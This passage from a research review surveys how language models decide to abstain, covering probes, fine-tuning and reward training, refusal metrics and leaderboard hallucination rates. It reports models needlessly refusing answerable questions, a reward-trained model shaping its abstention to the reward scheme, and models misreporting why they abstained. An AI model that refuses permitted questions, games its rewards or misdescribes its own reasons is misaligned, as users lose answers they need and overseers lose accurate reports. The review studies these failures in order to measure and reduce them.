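| Nobody knows the answer | SelfAware, KUQ | "What will mortgage rates be in ten years?" |

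Logistic-regression probes were trained on one dataset at a time and tested on the others without adjustment. The experiment used six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models.

| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average for each model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One math set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set to the other | 0.77–0.90 |
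| Between math and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between math and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes transferred reliably between datasets with the same reason for abstaining, even though they were trained classifiers like the one that lost a lot of recall in Lavi and colleagues' test. A likely explanation is that AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, so a misplaced threshold doesn't lower its score.

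Transfer between math and passages was unstable, and some probes ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The probes read activations from one layer in each model, chosen for its performance within the datasets. When four datasets were used to choose the layer, scores for transfer between math and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding two more datasets changed the chosen layer in three models, and the lowest score fell to 0.38. A probe trained on missing passages therefore may not recognize a question with missing details.

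In the last row, the SelfAware probe scored about 0.995 on its own dataset but did little better than guessing on SUM, which seems to show that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "information is missing". However, good transfer between SelfAware and KUQ could reflect only shared wording. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.94 on both datasets, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. In both datasets, the answerable questions come from factual question sets and the unanswerable ones come from elsewhere, so the two groups differ in style. On the math and passage sets, the same kind of classifier scored 44 to 72 points below the probes.

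Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the wording cue by subtracting the part of each activation that word frequencies could predict. Probes trained on the remainder still scored 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware. Their scores on SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, and Gemma 4 12B's rose from 0.51 to 0.80. In those three models, the original probes apparently transferred poorly in part because they relied on wording. Transfer remained weak in the other three, and the researchers consider it unresolved whether models represent the two reasons separately.

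Lavi and colleagues found some transfer from missing passages to questions nobody can answer. On SelfAware, their directions had F1 scores of 46 to 57 with the original thresholds and 71 to 79 with reset thresholds. On CREPE, whose questions rest on false premises, the scores reached only 59 to 62 after the reset.

Models can also have different kinds of gaps in their parametric knowledge. For instance, training LLaMA to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects didn't help it recognize its errors about familiar ones.

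### Conversations that become answerable

A question can start out unanswerable and become answerable as a conversation continues. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 such conversations that reveal a task one detail at a time. In one, a user wants to know how much a muffin sale will raise. The user gives the number of trays, the muffins per tray, the price and the share set aside for donation in separate messages. The label changes from underspecified to answerable once the model has every detail it needs.

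Probes trained on single questions transferred poorly to these conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models tested. In 74 to 98 percent of conversations, they classified the model as having enough information one or two messages before it did.

Probes trained on other conversations reached about 0.93, but a score based only on how far the conversation had progressed did equally well. In comparisons between conversations at the same message number, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, about the same on average as a word-frequency classifier. The single-question probes failed to detect when a conversation had become answerable, even though a classifier could detect this from the words alone.

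### Using a probe to control the model

Kamiński and colleagues then used the probes to decide when a model should answer. For single questions, they trained each probe on the other reasons for unanswerability and had the model abstain if the probe estimated a more than 50% chance that the question was unanswerable. They compared this with a one-line instruction to abstain. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model handled correctly, either by giving the right answer or by abstaining when the question was unanswerable.

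| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 37.8 | 37.8 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| Probe | 58.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 51.5 |
| One-line instruction | 63.6 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 58.2 |

The instruction worked better than the probe in every model. The researchers traced the probe's weaker results in Qwen and Granite to its threshold, which triggered abstention on 94 to 99 percent of the math problems but on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. The probes still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. No single threshold worked for every dataset because their scores fell in different ranges.

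In a test on conversations, probes trained on other conversations made the model ask a clarifying question instead of answering, and a simulated user supplied a missing detail. Between 74 and 88 percent of these questions came while information was still missing, compared with 54 to 58 percent when the timing was random.

Better timing didn't reliably improve answers. The probe raised final success in two models, made no clear difference in a third, and lowered Qwen's from 76.4 to 69.3 percent. A simpler method, restating all the user's messages before the final answer, raised Qwen's success to 83.7 percent. A controller that used the true labels did at most 8 points better than the probe, so more accurate detection would have helped only a little. Answering too early did little harm, because models usually revised their answers once the remaining details arrived. The simulated user replied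 only with prepared details and never misunderstood a question, so real conversations could be harder.

### Supervised and reward training on questions about time

Developers can train the model itself to abstain instead of adding a probe, but this may not transfer either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that abstention learned through fine-tuning transfers poorly between subjects.

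In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. According to one passage, Pierre Fabre was Anna Karina's husband from 1968 to 1974. A question about her husband from 1966 to 1967 should therefore get the reply "No Answer", but GPT-4o answered "Pierre Fabre".

The researchers trained some models on TimeQA's questions and target answers, and others by reinforcement learning after fine-tuning them on worked reasoning. They then tested both kinds on SQuAD 2.0 and on versions of two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and MMLU, with the correct option removed from some questions. For models trained on the easier version of TimeQA, the table shows the percentage of questions on which each model abstained, calculated from the researchers' counts.

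| Model and training | HellaSwag, unanswerable | MMLU, unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, none | 15 | 8 | 83 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, supervised | 18 | 12 | 69 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reward | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 3 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 14 | 17 | 69 | 22 |

Supervised training carried over best to SQuAD 2.0, which also asks questions about a supplied passage. The small model abstained on fewer unanswerable questions than before, but its needless abstentions fell by more, so its balanced accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The larger model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.73. On the multiple-choice tests, both models still answered more than four-fifths of the questions that had no correct option.

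The reward-trained model almost never abstained outside TimeQA, although it had abstained on 38 percent of the unanswerable questions in TimeQA's test. The rewards may explain part of this, since a correct abstention earned 1 point and an exactly correct answer earned 2. Only 12.4 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, so a model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would earn 0.124 points per question by always abstaining. If it always answered and was right on a share *q* of the answerable questions, it would earn 2 · 0.876 · *q*. Ignoring partial credit, always answering earns more whenever *q* is above about 0.07.

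When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50 percent, the cut-off under the same assumptions rose to 0.5, and the model learned to abstain on every question. These results don't show that reinforcement learning always transfers worse. The researchers tested only one size of reward-trained model, and that model's first training stage used different data than the supervised models did. Arora and colleagues' model did abstain on new kinds of questions, but every test prompt repeated the instructions used in training.

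### An internal signal that doesn't prevent an answer

A model's activations can distinguish unanswerable questions even when the model goes on to answer them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this gap in ten models using SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ. Before a model produces its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers calculated a margin,

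Δ = (highest score for a word that begins an answer) − (highest score for a word that begins an abstention),

so that the model should answer when Δ is zero or more. Its sign matched what the models went on to do 97.6 percent of the time.

The margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and describe it as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

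To find its source, they attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks. They trained the gates to increase the margin for answerable questions and reduce it for unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate to stay open or closed. They treated the components whose gates resisted this push as the important ones, a median of 5.2 percent of the total. Components that pushed toward answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that pushed toward abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

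Moderately amplifying the later components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Even before amplification, the models declined about a third of the questions they should have answered, so a bias toward answering can't explain all their errors. Many also occur because the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some questions.

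A small network that took each selected component as a separate input, instead of only their combined effect on the margin, raised average accuracy from 69.2 to 81.4 percent and cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. An equally small network given randomly chosen components reached only about 69 percent accuracy, so the gain depended on which components were selected.

The researchers then applied the network to two new datasets without retraining it. They also added two larger models, for which they had repeated the whole procedure. Average accuracy rose from 87 to 92 percent on HotpotQA and from 67 to 76 percent on SelfAware, and all 12 models improved on both. But HotpotQA's multi-step questions resemble MuSiQue's, and SelfAware's unanswerable questions lack answers for the same reason as KUQ's and share their wording cues. The gains are therefore evidence that learned abstention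 transfers to new datasets, but not that it transfers to questions that lack answers for a new reason.

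## What does abstention training cost in answers wrongly withheld?

Before any adjustment, the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied declined about a third of the questions they should have answered. Needless refusals are a bigger problem in use than most tests suggest, because a bank's customers ask far more questions that the assistant can answer than questions it can't.

### When out-of-scope queries are rare

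Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 queries, 5 percent of them out of scope. A detector catches 95 percent of the out-of-scope queries and wrongly flags 10 percent of the in-scope ones.

| | Out of scope | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 950 | 1,425 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 8,550 | 8,575 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 475 of the 1,425 flags are right, or one in three. In general, the precision of the flags is

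*πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *π* is the share of queries that are out of scope, *R* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *F* is the share of supported queries that it wrongly flags. With *R* and *F* fixed, precision depends heavily on *π*.

| Share of queries out of scope | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% |

A developer who trains and tests on equal numbers of supported and out-of-scope queries sees only the result in the first row. To keep 90 percent precision when 5 percent of queries are out of scope, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.6 percent of supported queries, instead of 10 percent. About half of the requests that Zaera and colleagues' commercial system rejected were ones it supported, so low precision also occurs in practice.

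If the assistant would have answered 80 percent of the 950 wrongly flagged queries correctly, flagging them withholds 760 correct answers and prevents 190 wrong ones.

Balanced training data also distorts the detector's probabilities, because it teaches the detector that a query is as likely to be out of scope as not. If only the proportions change after training, we can correct the estimate by converting it to odds:

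real odds = estimated odds × *π* / (1 − *π*).

At 5 percent, the last factor is 1/19. Multiplying by it turns an estimate of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, into odds of 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. The correction is less reliable for a detector trained on synthetic negatives, since real out-of-scope queries may not resemble the synthetic ones.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

As with rewards in reinforcement learning, the costs of the two errors determine the cut-off. If answering an out-of-scope query costs *A* and withholding an answer to a supported one costs *W*, withholding is cheaper on average when the probability *p* that a query is out of scope satisfies

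*p* > *W* / (*W* + *A*).

The last column below gives this threshold on the scale of a detector trained on balanced data, again assuming 5 percent of queries are out of scope.

| Cost of answering ÷ cost of withholding | Threshold on the real probability | Threshold on the detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 is therefore acting as if a wrong answer did 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The detector in the first table prevents 475 bad answers and withholds 950 others. Assuming all 950 would have been correct, the bank should use the detector only if a bad answer does more than twice as much harm as a needless refusal. If flagged queries go to an employee, each false flag does less harm, which justifies a lower threshold.

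### Offering "Unknown" as an option

The wording of a prompt can also cause needless refusals. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. The problems came from FLD, which contains artificial problems, and FOLIO, whose problems are written in ordinary language. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option, which was never correct because the premises settled every conclusion.

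| Model and dataset | Accuracy, two options (%) | Accuracy with "Unknown" (%) | Chose "Unknown" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

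On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose "Unknown" about 35 percent of the time. Adding the same option to four sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and medicine lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

Replacing the "Unknown" option with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, and that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the declined questions, the models got about 66 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models attributed at least 94.6 percent of their abstentions to the question being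 unanswerable rather than to their own inability.

The models abstained too often, but far from randomly. The figures in the table imply that they were right on about 91 percent of the questions they still answered, up from 79 percent of all questions before abstention training. If a model guesses whenever it can't solve a problem, 66 percent accuracy on the declined problems means that it could solve only about a third of them. Declining a question with a 66 percent chance of success is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the reward for a right one.

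The extra option may also make the task harder. A model with two options can pick whichever seems more likely, but when "Unknown" is available, it also has to check whether the premises settle the question, which they don't for some problems in the full datasets. This could explain why the multiple-choice questions were barely affected, though it fits the results for "Triangular" less well. The models chose "Unknown" much more often for problems where it was the correct answer.

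Ling and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B to find out which stage of training was responsible: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version trained from the pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone. They converted each layer's activations into word probabilities and measured how much offering "Unknown" as an option raised its probability. The increase appeared in the later layers and was largest in the fine-tuned version and smallest in the reinforcement-learning version, so they attribute the effect mainly to supervised fine-tuning. Since the reinforcement-learning version skipped fine-tuning, the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would remove the effect from a model that already had it.

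Tests of Gemma 4 models also linked instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, to more abstention. The smaller tuned models abstained more than their pretrained versions, but the gap had largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that tuning trains models to abstain both on questions that have no answer and on questions that are merely too hard, so nothing in the training teaches them to tell the two apart.

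### Abstaining too much and too little

AbstentionBench seems to show the opposite problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on its 20 datasets and found that they often answered questions they should have declined. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with the models they were built from (DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B). Reasoning training cut abstention on unanswerable questions by 24 percent on average, and abstention also fell in math and science. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another.

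Both findings can be true because they concern different errors. The 24 percent drop concerns unanswerable questions, in tests that did not generally offer abstention as an option. Ling and colleagues measured how often models declined answerable questions when the prompt listed that option. The same model could invent an answer about ski insurance in an ordinary chat, then choose "Unknown" on a form that asks about a card fee listed in the help pages.

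In both studies, the final response also sometimes differed from the reasoning before it. Reasoning models on AbstentionBench often expressed uncertainty and then gave a definite answer. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, an automatic classifier judged that the reasoning had reached the correct answer in 40.6 percent of the cases that ended in a needless "Unknown."

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models saved after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, while reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers reduced it. However, fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, which the researchers suspect were rare in the training data. Together with the other studies, these results suggest that training a model to imitate example responses usually makes it abstain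 more often, and that rewarding correct answers makes it abstain less often.

A fix for needless abstention can make models answer questions they should decline. Ling and colleagues recommend longer reasoning as such a fix, but on AbstentionBench it tended to reduce appropriate abstention. Prompts also affect abstention. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall on AbstentionBench without a significant loss of precision, whereas the model trained by Wang and colleagues stopped declining unanswerable questions without its instruction.

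Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was generally high. But about 45 percent of the questions were unanswerable in the version of the benchmark that Arora and colleagues used. The same models would be less precise at a bank where only 5 percent of queries were unanswerable.

### Checking whether a model refused the right questions

A model's refusal rate doesn't show whether it refuses the right questions. Telling the model to be cautious will raise the rate even if the additional refusals are random. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, therefore use two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, a new prompt requires it to answer every question it refused, which shows how many it would have gotten wrong.

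Suppose three models each refuse 50 of 100 questions, and each would get 50 right if it answered them all.

| Model | Refused, would be wrong | Refused, would be right | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.30 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

All three have the same refusal rate, but model A withholds 10 correct answers and model C withholds 25.

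The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A single response doesn't reveal either chance, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from the four counts. They assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow bell curves with correlation *ρ*. The model refuses when the refusal score passes one threshold, and would answer wrongly when the error score passes another. They find the *ρ* that best fits the counts and compute

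Refusal Index = (6/*π*) · arcsin(*ρ*/2),

where *π* is the usual constant, 3.14. For model A, *ρ* is 0.81 and the index is 0.80.

The researchers tested five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The refusal rate's standard deviation across prompts averaged 39 percent of its mean, compared with 9 percent for the Refusal Index. Asking for caution thus mostly moved the models along their risk–coverage curves without improving their choice of what to refuse. Gemma-3-12B's Refusal Index varied more than the other models', at 23 percent.

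Across 16 models from 2025 or earlier, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Claude models and most Qwen models were better at refusing than their accuracy predicted, while Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models were worse. Missing evidence made the task harder. Five models averaged 0.48 on Wikipedia questions answered from memory, but 0.32 when half the questions came with passages that lacked the answer.

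The index only works on questions with known answers, and a lucky guess in the second pass makes a sensible refusal look needless. It also ranked models less consistently than accuracy did across eight test settings, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings score 0.25. It may therefore be more useful for comparing prompts for one model than for ranking different models.

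### How leading models compare

The most current comparison comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The company calls one of its measures the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it refused or answered only in part. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

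Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives a rate of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 percent accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 57 percent of those it didn't get right (its hallucination rate). Settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so no other model can score above 64. With accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, the net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), so another model's accuracy can be at most (0.64 + *h*)/(1 + *h*).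 The table uses this limit for the other four models, assuming their published rates still hold.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | About 57% | 79% | About 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | At most 77% | At least 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | At most 76% | At least 12% |
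| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | At most 68% | 4–11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | At most 65% | 1–4% |

Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable 5.2's. So the most accurate models guess on more than half of the questions they miss, but they miss fewer questions. Carbon guessed more often than Argon in October but had the best net score, so it must have answered more questions correctly. At medium effort, Carbon's guessing rate was only 4 percent.

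Models can sometimes guess less without losing accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, and was no less accurate. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the lowest such rate was 28 percent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so these older rates aren't directly comparable with the current ones.

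A model can have a low hallucination rate and still refuse too many questions. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8 percent. Each needless refusal lowers the rate because it adds a question to the denominator but no wrong answer to the numerator. Forcing Argon to answer the questions it refused would show how many it could have answered correctly.

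Which model is best also depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels three correct ones, Fable 5.2's score falls from 67 to about 43. A model with 60 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4 percent would score 58 under the usual rule and 55 under the stricter one.
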